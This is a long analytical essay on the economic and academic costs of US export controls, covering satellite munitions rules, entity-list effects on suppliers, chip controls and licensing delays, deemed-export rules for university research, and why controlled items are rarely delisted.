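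That same year President Clinton had moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's Munitions List (USML) to the Commerce Department's list. Congress reversed the move by law in October 1998, while a House committee was still investigating the launches. From March 15, 1999, satellites and their parts were again controlled as munitions, and the president could not change that without a new act of Congress.

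Congress was worried about China, but the law covered sales to everyone. An American company now needed a State Department license to sell a television satellite to a British or Japanese operator, and often a separate approval before its engineers could discuss technical details with the customer. The munitions rules also had no minimum for American content, unlike Commerce's 25 percent rule, so one American component could bring a whole European satellite under US re-export control.

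Alcatel Space, a French company that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, advertised satellites as "ITAR-free," meaning they contained nothing covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules that go with the USML. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. Their main attraction was that they could use cheap Chinese launches, which American policy barred for satellites with American parts. But the company sold only a handful of them, and Congress wanted to keep American technology off Chinese rockets. American suppliers also lost business on satellites that were never going to China. That loss is more clearly a cost of the controls' breadth, but it is much harder to count.

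The American share of the world satellite market fell. Industry groups often put it at 73 percent in 1995 and 25 percent in 2005. But 1995 was well before the law took effect, and commercial operators typically ordered only about 20 large satellites a year, so a single order could move a country's share by five percentage points. Estimates based on manufacturing revenue show a smaller drop, from roughly 60 percent in the late 1990s to roughly 40 percent in the following decade.

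Some of that drop would have happened anyway. In the late 1990s American companies led the work on dozens of satellites for the telephone networks Iridium and Globalstar, both of which went bankrupt. The telecoms crash after 2000 cut orders everywhere, while European builders were improving with help from their governments.

Surveys of suppliers come closer to isolating the effect of the rules. The Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory surveyed about 200 space companies and business units for a 2007 report. The companies blamed the munitions rules for about $2.4 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. That is about $600 million a year, the price of perhaps three or four large communications satellites. They also spent about $50 million a year on compliance, and relative to foreign sales, the burden was heaviest for small suppliers. In a later Commerce survey,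 companies estimated that they lost $1 billion to $2 billion in sales to export controls from 2009 to 2012. These figures could be too high, because a company that dislikes a rule may blame it for an order it lost on price. The losses still suggest that the rules did real harm, but at this size they are unlikely to explain the whole fall in market share.

In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most commercial communications satellites could leave the USML without harming national security. A law signed in January 2013 gave the president back the power to move them, and most returned to Commerce's list in November 2014. The law let officials loosen controls on sales to allies but still barred exports of these satellites to China, which had been Congress's original worry.

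### When a Chinese customer is restricted

The most detailed evidence on more recent controls concerns American companies whose Chinese customers were added to a restricted-party list of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected the names of 732 restricted Chinese companies and institutions by hand, then used a commercial database of business relationships to find their American suppliers. Only 92 of the Chinese parties appeared in the database with suppliers, so the study mostly covers buyers large enough for their business relationships to be public.

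The researchers compared each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no restricted customers. For most outcomes, they looked at the three years before and after the restriction.

| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price, about 20 trading days after the announcement | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
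| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average level |
| Number of employees | Down 6.6% |
| Investment in plant and equipment | No significant change |

Banks also lent more cautiously to these companies, making smaller term loans, charging higher interest and requiring earlier repayment, although they did not reduce credit lines.

The share price estimate comes from 250 announcements affecting 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. A 2.5 percent fall cut the average supplier's market value by $857 million, which adds up to about $130 billion. This is a one-time change based on investors' guesses about all future profits, so it can't be compared with an annual figure such as the $9.3 billion estimate for 1985. Investors may also have marked down the shares because they expected more restrictions or Chinese retaliation.

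The other results are relative to similar companies, so a supplier whose revenue was "down" 8.6 percent may still have been growing. The researchers also left 17 of the 156 cases out of the estimates of revenue, profit and jobs because an earlier restriction on the same customer had moved the supplier's share price less than a later one. Their reason was that some early listings covered only a minor subsidiary, but choosing cases partly by how badly investors reacted could make the losses look larger. The results were similar but noisier with those cases included.

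Crosignani and colleagues call the losses "collateral damage," but BIS meant to stop some of those sales. Suppliers' treatment of their other Chinese customers is better evidence of unintended loss. After one customer went on a list, suppliers became 50 to 75 percent more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, and they signed up 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. These percentages are large partly because the numbers are small: the average affected supplier ended about one relationship with an unlisted Chinese customer every two years. Still, suppliers reacted sizably to a rule that did not apply to those customers. They may have feared that the goods would be passed on to a listed company, or that BIS would restrict the other customers next.

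The suppliers did not make up the lost business elsewhere. Over three years they gained no significant number of customers in the United States, and customers in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia did not become a larger share of the total. The restricted Chinese companies adjusted more easily, replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones so that their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue also rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States, particularly those in allied countries. This suggests that some of the lost American business went to other Western firms, although the data cover only each firm's total revenue, not its sales to China.

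*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), a Census Bureau study of the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia, found a similar spillover. Affected companies became less likely to ship the restricted goods to Russia, but they also exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had smaller payrolls on average. One possible explanation is that a company that loses an important foreign market can no longer afford the staff who handled its other exports. However, the restrictions covered oil equipment, and the price of oil collapsed later that year, which would have hurt sellers of such equipment everywhere. The result depends on how well the comparison companies account for the fall in oil prices.

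### Studies that find little loss

In *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024) found no evidence in customs data from 2017 to 2021 that controls reduced American exports to China, except in transport equipment. They matched entries on the Commerce Control List (CCL) to ten-digit trade codes, partly with machine learning, and compared exports of controlled goods to China with exports of the same goods to other countries. Exports of other controlled goods to China either did not change or rose in comparison. China's retaliatory tariffs did reduce American exports.

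Even a ten-digit trade code can cover both controlled and uncontrolled goods, which would hide some losses. The data also end before the chip rules of October 2022. But the finding is less surprising given how little trade is now licensed. Deseatnicov and colleagues cite BIS figures for 2022 showing that companies exported $1.1 billion of goods to China under BIS licenses, or 0.72 percent of the $153.8 billion total. The worldwide share was about 0.4 percent. In 1985, roughly 40 percent of American manufactured exports needed a license. The 1985 figure counts only manufactured exports, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

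Basker and Kamal found that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. Exporters can still ship most of these goods to most places without a license, so they have more to classify and check but seldom have to apply for one. Part of the doubling may come from military items that moved from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's research center, examines the newer chip rules using monthly trade in 32 categories of chips, materials and chipmaking equipment from January 2017 to August 2024. It estimates that the controls reduced US exports of chips to China by 21 percent, about as much as a tax of 4 to 7 percent would have. It finds no significant effect on US exports of chipmaking equipment, but other countries' exports of this equipment to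 China rose by 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan.

Chinese chipmakers were probably buying all the equipment they could, partly because they expected further restrictions, and American companies missed out on some of the growth. If the $11.5 billion were business that Americans had lost to Europe and Japan, US equipment exports should have fallen, but they did not. Some American toolmakers also have factories in Singapore, one of the places whose equipment exports rose.

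US export figures can also understate American companies' losses. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company makes them, so a canceled shipment from Taiwan to China does not reduce US exports. Bonnet and colleagues found that Taiwan was the only other supplier whose exports of chips and equipment to China fell. The largest American losses may therefore appear in Taiwan's trade figures.

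### What chip companies reported

Companies report those losses in their own accounts. Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that the new license requirement for its H20 chip had led it to take a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could no longer sell, and had kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion of orders in the quarter it was reporting. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. BISblocked these sales deliberately. Nvidia's total revenue for the reported quarter was still 69 percent higher than a year earlier.

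American chipmakers had complained for years that controls would hurt them, while the AI boom kept lifting their revenue to new records, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. Makers of chipmaking equipment were more exposed. In February 2025 Applied Materials, the largest American one, gave investors a lukewarm revenue forecast and cited the risk of new controls. In October it estimated that the Affiliates Rule would cost it about $600 million in the following fiscal year, roughly 2 percent of its revenue. BIS suspended the rule a few weeks later, so most of that loss may never have happened.

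Chipmakers' main long-term argument is that lost sales in China will leave them with less money for research. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), tests this. For the paper, Andreas Schumacher examined 30 leading chip companies, using their statements to investors to decide which ones the controls had affected.

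After BIS restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, companies raised their research spending by about 30 percent over two years, whether or not the restrictions affected them. Patent filings rose 21 percent at the affected companies and 12 percent at the others. After the 2022 chip controls, affected companies raised research spending by 68 percent and the others by 27 percent.

Export controls did not cause companies to spend more on research. The companies that BIS restricted in 2022 made hardware for AI data centers, the fastest-growing part of the industry, and they might have spent even more if they had kept their Chinese customers. The comparison does show that the controls had not caused the decline in research that critics predicted, at least while demand elsewhere was booming, but it can't show what would happen in a slump.

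*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy institute, models a more pessimistic case in which American chip companies lose the Chinese market completely. This is a reasonable way to study a worst case, but it assumes a much larger loss than existing controls have caused, so the results don't measure what those controls have cost.

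### Chinese replacements

American companies worry most about losing Chinese customers permanently. A customer that has spent years learning to do without American tools may not come back, even if the US government drops the control.

Some of the best evidence about how Chinese companies respond to controls comes from a 2007 US rule that required licenses for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew they were for military use in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported those goods with firms that had imported goods the rule narrowly excluded. The affected firms sharply cut their imports of the controlled products and increased research spending by 49 percent and patenting by 41 percent. Their patents covered unrelated subjects as well as substitutes for the missing imports.

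The comparison with goods that the rule narrowly excluded makes it hard to attribute the whole increase in patents to China's general growth. The controls seem to have given Chinese firms a reason to do research that they would otherwise have put off. But more patents do not necessarily mean better products, and in 2007 these firms were not trying to replace anything as difficult as the most advanced chipmaking machines.

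Researchers at CSIS disagree about how much the controls matter in chipmaking. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that American restrictions are encouraging Chinese factories to replace American machines with ones from China or third countries, which costs American toolmakers revenue that would have paid for research. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, however, argues that Beijing was determined to build its own equipment industry long before the controls. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the main chip restrictions, and its competitor AMEC got an investment from a state chip fund in 2015.

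Both arguments can be right. State money gave Chinese toolmakers the means to build machines, but Chinese chip factories had little reason to choose them over better American models until they risked losing access to those models. The early subsidies are strong evidence that American companies would have lost some of this market even without controls, so it is unreasonable to count every Chinese machine as a sale lost because of the controls.

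Foreign competitors also gain when their governments are less strict. *Peers and Tiers and US High-Tech Export Controls* (Sundaram and Richardson, 2013) estimated how much high-technology trade ten exporting countries would normally do with each buyer. Buyers seen as security threats imported half the expected amount. But some exporters other than the United States sold more than expected to the buyers seen as the greatest threats, which suggests that their governments enforced shared controls less strictly. When an American company loses an order this way, there is no gain in security.

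Shared controls may also benefit trade. Fan, Handley and Limão (2026) found that countries in the same control regimes traded considerably more with each other between 1965 and 2010, an increase about as large as that associated with trade agreements. A government may be more willing to allow exports of sensitive goods to a country that will control them in turn. But regime members also tend to be rich allies with other reasons to trade, so the regimes may explain only part of the increase.

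### Waiting for a license

A company can lose a sale while waiting for BIS to approve it. The law gives officials 90 days to decide on an application, following steps described in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. Commerce has nine days to decide the case, return it, ask for more information or refer it to the Defense, Energy or State Department. A department that receives a referral has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and sometimes to a higher one. Officials can pause the deadline only for a few reasons, such as waiting for the exporter to answer a question.

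Export license applications took an average of 38 days to process in fiscal 2023 and 62 days in 2025. In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, Timura and Toussaint (2026) describe processing times as the longest in more than 30 years. The Commerce Department's own average was 27 days in the mid-1980s, when it handled four times as many applications.

Nearly all of the increase in the average review time came before the staff cuts under the second Trump administration, although critics have mostly blamed that administration for the slowdown. BIS reported that the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, under President Biden. In a letter to BIS that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, critics accused the agency of slowing its reviews "to a trickle" and connected the delays to the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff.

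The average may also leave out the worst delays, because it covers only applications that officials finished. If BIS sets a difficult case aside for a year, the case doesn't affect the average until BIS decides it. At the 2025 rate of 30,500 applications taking 62 days each, about 5,200 would be under review on a typical day, compared with about 4,000 in fiscal 2023. Cases that BIS was holding indefinitely would add to that number.

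Waits were longer for some products. Licenses to ship older chips and advanced circuits to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to chip industry figures reported by Transport Topics. These sales seem among the most harmless that require a license. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* also found that technology exporters waited much longer than the official 38 days, although its sample leaned heavily toward chip-related products, which officials examine more closely.

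A July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, gives a sense of what delays cost. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 66 percent of companies had waited at least three months for a license and 31 percent had waited one to two years. Of the companies with delayed licenses:

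- 82 percent said that buyers could get a comparable product from a supplier outside the United States
- 73 percent had lost sales to Chinese competitors
- 55 percent had lost sales to other foreign competitors
- 36 percent had lost at least tens of millions of dollars

Only 31 companies took part, and some didn't answer every question. All four percentages in the list are multiples of one-eleventh, so they may describe just 11 companies' answers, in which case "36 percent" means four companies. Companies with a grievance were also more likely to respond, and they had an interest in describing foreign products as comparable. The survey is good evidence that some companies have lost a lot of money while waiting, but poor evidence of how common such losses are.

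In the council's larger annual survey a year earlier, 56 percent of companies reported losing sales to Chinese competitors, and nearly half reported losing sales to competitors from other countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Companies Report Losing China Sales Due to Export Controls, Survey Shows* (2025). Neither survey separates sales that BIS wanted to stop from sales it would have approved.

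Several causes of the delays are unrelated to the number of products on the lists. BIS has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. Chip licenses for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also came with promises of matching investment in the United States, which officials had to negotiate case by case. The Government Accountability Office found that BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016, even though controls on China and Russia had greatly increased its work, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

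A broad list worsens the effects of a shortage of licensing officers, because routine applications take their time away from suspicious ones, as they did in the 1980s. The November 2026 chip rule will probably lengthen the queue, since it extends license requirements to five more countries.

### Penalties and guidance

Companies that never apply for a license do most of the compliance work. They have to classify their products, check buyers against the restricted lists and keep records in case officials ask. In the council's 2025 survey, 62 percent of companies named checking customers in China as their main compliance problem. China's counterespionage law may forbid sending some of the required information abroad.

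Good recent figures on what companies of different sizes spend on export control compliance are scarce, but much of the cost does not depend on how much a company sells. Suppose one compliance specialist costs $150,000 a year. That is 5 percent of export sales for a company that exports $3 million of goods a year, and 0.05 percent for one that exports $300 million. The larger company will need more specialists, but probably not 100 times as many. The satellite suppliers reported the same imbalance in 2007.

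Companies can also be fined for mistakes. Under the 2018 export control law, the civil penalty for each violation can reach the greater of $300,000, before adjustments for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A company that wrongly ships a $5 million machine could owe $10 million. Deliberate violations can bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) warns that penalties are rising and that a bill in Congress could raise the maximum further. By October 2026 fines had reached three times their recent average, according to a Newsroom America summary of CSIS research. A few very large cases can triple an average, so this does not mean that a typical exporter faces three times the risk. Heavier fines are a sensible way to deter smuggling, such as the sale of advanced chips through front companies,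 but they also make it more important for honest exporters to get a clear answer from BIS before shipping.

Those answers have become harder to get. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found that BIS had become slower and less engaged with the public, partly because of staff turnover and the government shutdown. BIS postponed the annual conference where it normally explains new rules. It also reportedly stopped most meetings of its six technical advisory committees, where company engineers can tell officials that a threshold is out of date or that a foreign competitor sells the same product. In the council's 2026 survey, 57 percent of companies complained of unreliable communication from licensing officers, and some could not reach an officer by phone.

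Powers (2026) argues in *Mind the Gap* that BIS needs to keep compliance manageable as it steps up enforcement. A large exporter can pay a law firm to interpret an unclear rule, but a small one may turn down an order from an unfamiliar buyer in Malaysia as too risky, even if the product is harmless and the sale would have been legal.

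## How did controls on know-how affect research and teaching?

Universities sometimes need an export license even when nothing leaves the country. If a professor in Ohio shows a Chinese doctoral student confidential drawings for building a controlled machine, American law treats this as an export to China.

The Commerce Control List (CCL) covers many listed items and the know-how to develop, produce or use them. A control on blueprints would do little if an engineer could explain them to a visitor, so the rules also cover speech. Under the August 2026 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a person can "release" technology by talking or writing about it, or by letting a foreigner inspect equipment that reveals it.

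Releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States is usually called a "deemed export." It needs a license if sending the same technology to that person's home country would need one. The home country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would treat a Chinese citizen who has since become Canadian as a Canadian. Green card holders and people with refugee status or asylum are exempt.

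The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* justify the deemed export rule by arguing that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory. The Bucy report made much the same argument about teaching foreign companies. The argument is a good one when people take the knowledge home. But students who stay and join American companies keep it in the country, and the rule still covers them until they get green cards.

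### A student and a fermenter

Drug companies use fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes, to make vaccines. A weapons program could use one to grow anthrax, so the CCL covers certain models, some of the filters used with them, and the know-how for making both. Suppose a doctoral student from China works in a university laboratory that has a controlled fermenter, and that sending this know-how to China would require a license.

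| What happens | Does the university need a license? |
|---|---|
| The student runs the fermenter, using the manual that came with it | No |
| The student also maintains it and fixes a faulty valve | No |
| The manufacturer lends the laboratory confidential drawings for building a controlled filter, and the student studies them | Yes |
| The student designs a new filter in a project whose results the laboratory will publish | No |
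| The university decides to keep the new design secret and sell it, then shows it to a second Chinese student | Yes |
| The laboratory ships the fermenter to a partner in China | Yes, an ordinary export license |

The first two answers depend on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "use," which comprises six activities: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Know-how counts only if it covers all six, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, and researchers rarely overhaul or refurbish their equipment. BIS reasons that someone who could do all six would know enough to copy or improve the machine. Some CCL entries name particular activities instead, so a laboratory can't rely on the six-part test for everything it owns.

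The drawings need a license, even if the student never touches a filter, because they would teach the student how to build one.

The fourth and fifth answers depend on whether the laboratory intends to publish. That distinction came out of a dispute between the government and the universities in the early 1980s.

### Papers withdrawn from conferences

Export law had covered technical data since 1949. But Wallerstein, in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, dates the drive to control unclassified research to early 1980, just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That February, the American Vacuum Society learned that it needed an export license to admit Soviet-bloc scientists to a conference on bubble memory, a kind of computer storage.

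In December 1980 the director of a Pentagon program on very fast chips suggested that only US citizens and immigrants should work on Pentagon-supported research. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested. They wrote that the only realistic way to contain the chip research was to classify all of it. They thought this would be self-defeating because most university scientists would rather change fields than work under such limits.

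A year later the State Department asked four universities to restrict a visit by N. V. Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert. He could discuss theory, but he could not see any Pentagon-funded research, even if it was unclassified. Stanford refused to receive him on those terms.

Senior officials made their case in public in January 1982. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote that the Soviet Union had organized "a massive, systematic effort" to get Western technology. His deputy, Frank Carlucci, argued that scientific exchanges were one-sided and that the scientists Moscow sent were often directly involved in military research. Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, suggested that scientists voluntarily submit papers for government review before publishing them. The Soviet documents used in the Pentagon's 1985 white paper leave little doubt that the effort was large, but the Soviets could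 still have obtained most of their material outside universities.

Enforcement was sometimes clumsy. In April 1982 customs officers seized a computer tape of the Science Citation Index, a guide to published papers, on its way to the library of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. The publisher had sent such tapes for years. Officials were worried about the technology of the tape, not the information on it.

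The largest confrontation came that August, at an optical engineering conference in San Diego. With less than ten days' notice, the Defense Department told many researchers they could not present their unclassified papers because Soviet scientists and other foreigners would be in the audience. The conference lost more than 150 of its 626 papers, about a quarter.

### The Corson panel

By then the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation were sponsoring a National Academies study of the problem, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. In its 1982 report, the panel agreed that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it directly relevant to weapons. But it found a strong consensus that "very little" of it had come from universities and open scientific communication.

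The panel meant "very little" in comparison with other routes. It acknowledged that Soviet agencies used universities, and it reported that some exchange visitors had intelligence assignments. It was most concerned about the know-how a visitor could pick up during a long stay on a research project, and it expected campuses to become more attractive targets as their research moved closer to practical use.

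The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, with little time between the basic science and its application.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production methods.
- Transferring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
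- The United States is the only source, or the other friendly countries that could supply it have equally secure controls.

This test was much harder to meet than the CCL's. For example, a technique that Soviet scientists could learn just as well in Stockholm would have failed the last condition if Swedish controls were weaker than US controls.

The panel thought the government should consider classifying research that would clearly lead to military products in a short time. For the few other projects that met all four conditions, it would have let contracts exclude citizens of certain countries and give the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, though the university would have kept the right to publish. The panel did not want officials to use export rules for these cases.

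### The 1985 directive

President Reagan responded in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The products of such research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If security required control of federally funded work, the government was supposed to classify it. Agencies had to consider classification before awarding the money, so researchers would know the terms before they started instead of a few days before a conference.

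The directive also barred any other restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes." Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the policy in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (Physics Today) but warned that this exception needed watching because the export control laws were also statutes.

BIS later relied on that exception. In *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (Federal Register, 2006), it distinguished between the results of fundamental research, which need no license, and the conduct of the research, which may need one if someone releases controlled technology. Universities had complained that deemed-export licensing was inconsistent with the directive. BIS had the better reading of the text, but under that reading the directive protects a finished paper more fully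 than the laboratory work behind it.

The public confrontations stopped. In *The Critical Technologies Approach*, Fogleman and Viator (1990) reported that agencies had come to apply the controls more narrowly. But Fogleman and Viator still worried that scientists would hold back ideas for fear of prosecution because the legal framework was so broad. This may have happened, but it is very hard to measure because unwritten papers leave no record.

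### Where the exclusion stops

Universities usually call the resulting rule the fundamental research exclusion. Technology that arises during fundamental research, or results from it, falls outside the Commerce rules if the researchers intend to publish it. They can then share it with a student of any nationality. The rules also exclude most published information and anything a professor teaches in a catalog course or its teaching laboratory.

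The exclusion covers the results of research, but not controlled technology used in it. The student in the example therefore could not see the manufacturer's drawings, even if the laboratory planned to publish all its own findings. The exclusion also doesn't cover goods, so a laboratory may need a license to send a foreign partner a microbe or a machine used in completely open research.

Agreements with sponsors can also take research outside the exclusion. Research stays within it if a company reviews a draft only to protect its patents, with no more than a brief delay to publication, or to make sure the draft doesn't accidentally reveal secrets the company supplied. If the company can forbid publication for other reasons, the results are subject to the Commerce rules until that restriction ends.

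A government contract may require official approval before publication or keep foreign nationals off the project. The results then qualify for the exclusion only if the university has met those conditions and is free to publish. A university that breaks such a condition could therefore violate export law as well as its contract. A general reminder in the contract to follow export laws does not affect the exclusion.

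Under older BIS guidance, sharing technology with a visiting scholar on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List counts as sharing it with that organization, because it still employs the scholar. Sharing may then require a license even for technology that isn't on the CCL, though not for published information or the results of open research.

### Evidence of cost

In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general argued that the deemed-export rules were too loose. The inspector general wanted BIS to go by a person's country of birth instead of citizenship, and to replace the "and" in the definition of "use" with "or." Under the second change, just running the fermenter could have required a license.

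BIS received 311 comments, including submissions from 88 academic institutions. Nearly all the comments on country of birth, and most of those on "use", opposed the proposed changes. In 2006 BIS rejected both changes. It concluded that the new definition of "use" would have imposed a substantial licensing burden without a corresponding benefit to security.

Neither side had much evidence. Commenters noted that the inspector general had found no case of anyone illegally passing controlled "use" technology to a foreign national. But the commenters who predicted many more license applications had mostly counted their foreign students and employees, not the controlled machines those people might use. Some companies said they had always read "and" as "or", so they were already following a stricter rule than the law required.

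Most of the burden on universities probably comes from checking whether they need a license. According to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, most university research involves no deemed exports, but someone still has to confirm this for each doubtful project. Employers also have to state on certain work-visa petitions whether the person will need a license for controlled technology, according to the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, so the question comes up even for researchers who will never see anything controlled.

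Waiting for a license can be a serious problem for short visits. BIS applications of all kinds took an average of 62 days in 2025, so a researcher on a six-month stay could spend a third of it without access to the controlled material.

Universities also object to separate rules for particular fields. COGR, an association of research universities, argued in its *Comment Letter* that a special deemed-export policy for quantum technology would unnecessarily complicate compliance.

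Two later National Academies studies criticized the broader approach. A 2009 committee led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and John Hennessy, then president of Stanford, concluded that controls designed for the Cold War were harming American security as well as the economy. A 2022 study recommended managing specific risks instead of trying to protect whole technologies. These are informed judgments rather than measurements, and some committee members came from universities that had to comply with the rules.

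### Evidence of risk

Sensitive military know-how can leak from universities. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of violating the Arms Export Control Act by giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to restricted data from an Air Force project on drones. He was sentenced to four years in prison. The case is a poor argument for tighter controls on civilian research, because the data were already under the stricter munitions rules.

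More recent allegations concern open collaboration. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law firm's review, describes letters that two congressional chairmen sent to NASA and the FBI that February about a Stanford professor. According to the letters, the professor also held a post at a Chinese research center on the Entity List. Of the professor's about 58 co-written papers that acknowledged Energy Department support, 31 were with that center. Those papers are public, so they don't show that controlled technology leaked. The more serious worry is that co-authors may have shared unpublished information, which a count of papers can't reveal.

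### Pressure through funding

The exclusion was still in force in 2026, but the government was increasingly using conditions on research funding to restrict work that the exclusion exempts. Export rules mainly restrict what information a university shares, but the newer funding conditions concern who its partners are, and can therefore discourage a joint project even if the researchers publish everything.

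A bill introduced in both houses of Congress in September 2025 would bar federal money for fundamental research with a broad group of institutions, including any Chinese university that does defense work. Congress left another proposal out of its annual defense law. It would have made universities track researchers who had left, if their Pentagon-funded research related to export-controlled dual-use items, and report any later work for designated foreign entities.

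The Affiliates Rule could also affect research partnerships if its suspension ends in January 2027. The Association of American Universities and two other groups warned BIS that universities might turn down worthwhile projects when they couldn't find out who owned a foreign partner. Their letter gives no estimate of the cost.

In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities, including Harvard, to review their foreign ties. Combs and Ruthven (2026) reported in *Pentagon orders security review of 30 universities* that universities could lose federal funding over links to certain institutions in China, Russia or Iran. Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that some had begun cutting research ties by October. A university that could lose federal funding has good reason to end a doubtful partnership without first checking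 whether it involved controlled technology.

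## Why is it hard to take items off the lists?

Restricting is the safer choice for the officials who maintain the control lists, as it is for a university with a doubtful foreign partner. If officials take a machine off the list and it turns up in a foreign weapons plant, Congress will ask who approved the change. An American company that loses an order because of a control may never learn why the customer went elsewhere, and nobody in Washington has to explain the loss.

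The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale made headlines in 1987, two months after the Allen report came out. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the affair ended any serious chance of looser controls under President Reagan, although CoCom already banned the sale and presumably still would have under a shorter list.

In the early 1990s, some State and Defense Department officials drew a similar lesson from Iraq. GAO reported in 1993 that they worried about handing sensitive items to Commerce, citing the many licenses it had approved for Iraq before the invasion of Kuwait. Commerce officials answered that they had lacked a legal basis to refuse many of those licenses.

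### Who can block a removal

Several departments have a say in what the Commerce Control List (CCL) covers, and an objection from one of them can delay a removal for months or years. If an entry comes from an international list, other governments have to agree as well. The United States has committed to controlling everything on the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists. The arrangement's 42 members change those lists only by consensus, at a yearly meeting, so any one of them can keep an item listed.

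Adding an item is easier than removing one because the United States can act first and seek its partners' agreement later. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, many companies objected that foreign suppliers could undercut a control that only Americans had to obey. BIS replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement.

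Governments seldom remove whole entries from the lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) revised 42 entries, added one, and removed one that covered software no longer in use. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016) revised 58 entries and added two.

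These counts leave out deletions within entries. In 2016 BIS dropped a paragraph on hydraulic fluids that were going out of use and another on aircraft seals made from a fluorine-based rubber. Governments had controlled the seals because they thought the fluorine made them resist heat and chemicals, but testing showed otherwise. The members also raise thresholds. In 2014, for example, they doubled the bandwidth at which controls apply to certain signal analyzers, which test radio equipment, to allow for a newer Wi-Fi standard. That probably helped exporters more than deleting the hydraulic fluids did, because hardly anyone was still buying them.

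Exporters can do little to force a removal. Since 1949 Congress has exempted most decisions about the lists from the usual public comment requirements and from nearly all court review. BIS often asks for comments anyway, sometimes after a control has taken effect, and these comments can affect the rules. One company pointed out that the 2022 rule, as worded, covered a type of tungsten-coating machine that chip factories had used for more than two decades. BIS made the entry more specific a year later.

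Officials who want to remove an item also lack evidence. GAO told Congress in 2007 that neither State nor Commerce had assessed how well its controls worked. Without such an assessment, officials can't easily show that a control achieves nothing, so the item stays on the list by default.

### When caution is reasonable

Officials may have good reason to keep a control of doubtful value. They can lift it later, but they can't take back a machine that a foreign arms factory has already installed, or the knowledge its engineers have gained from it.

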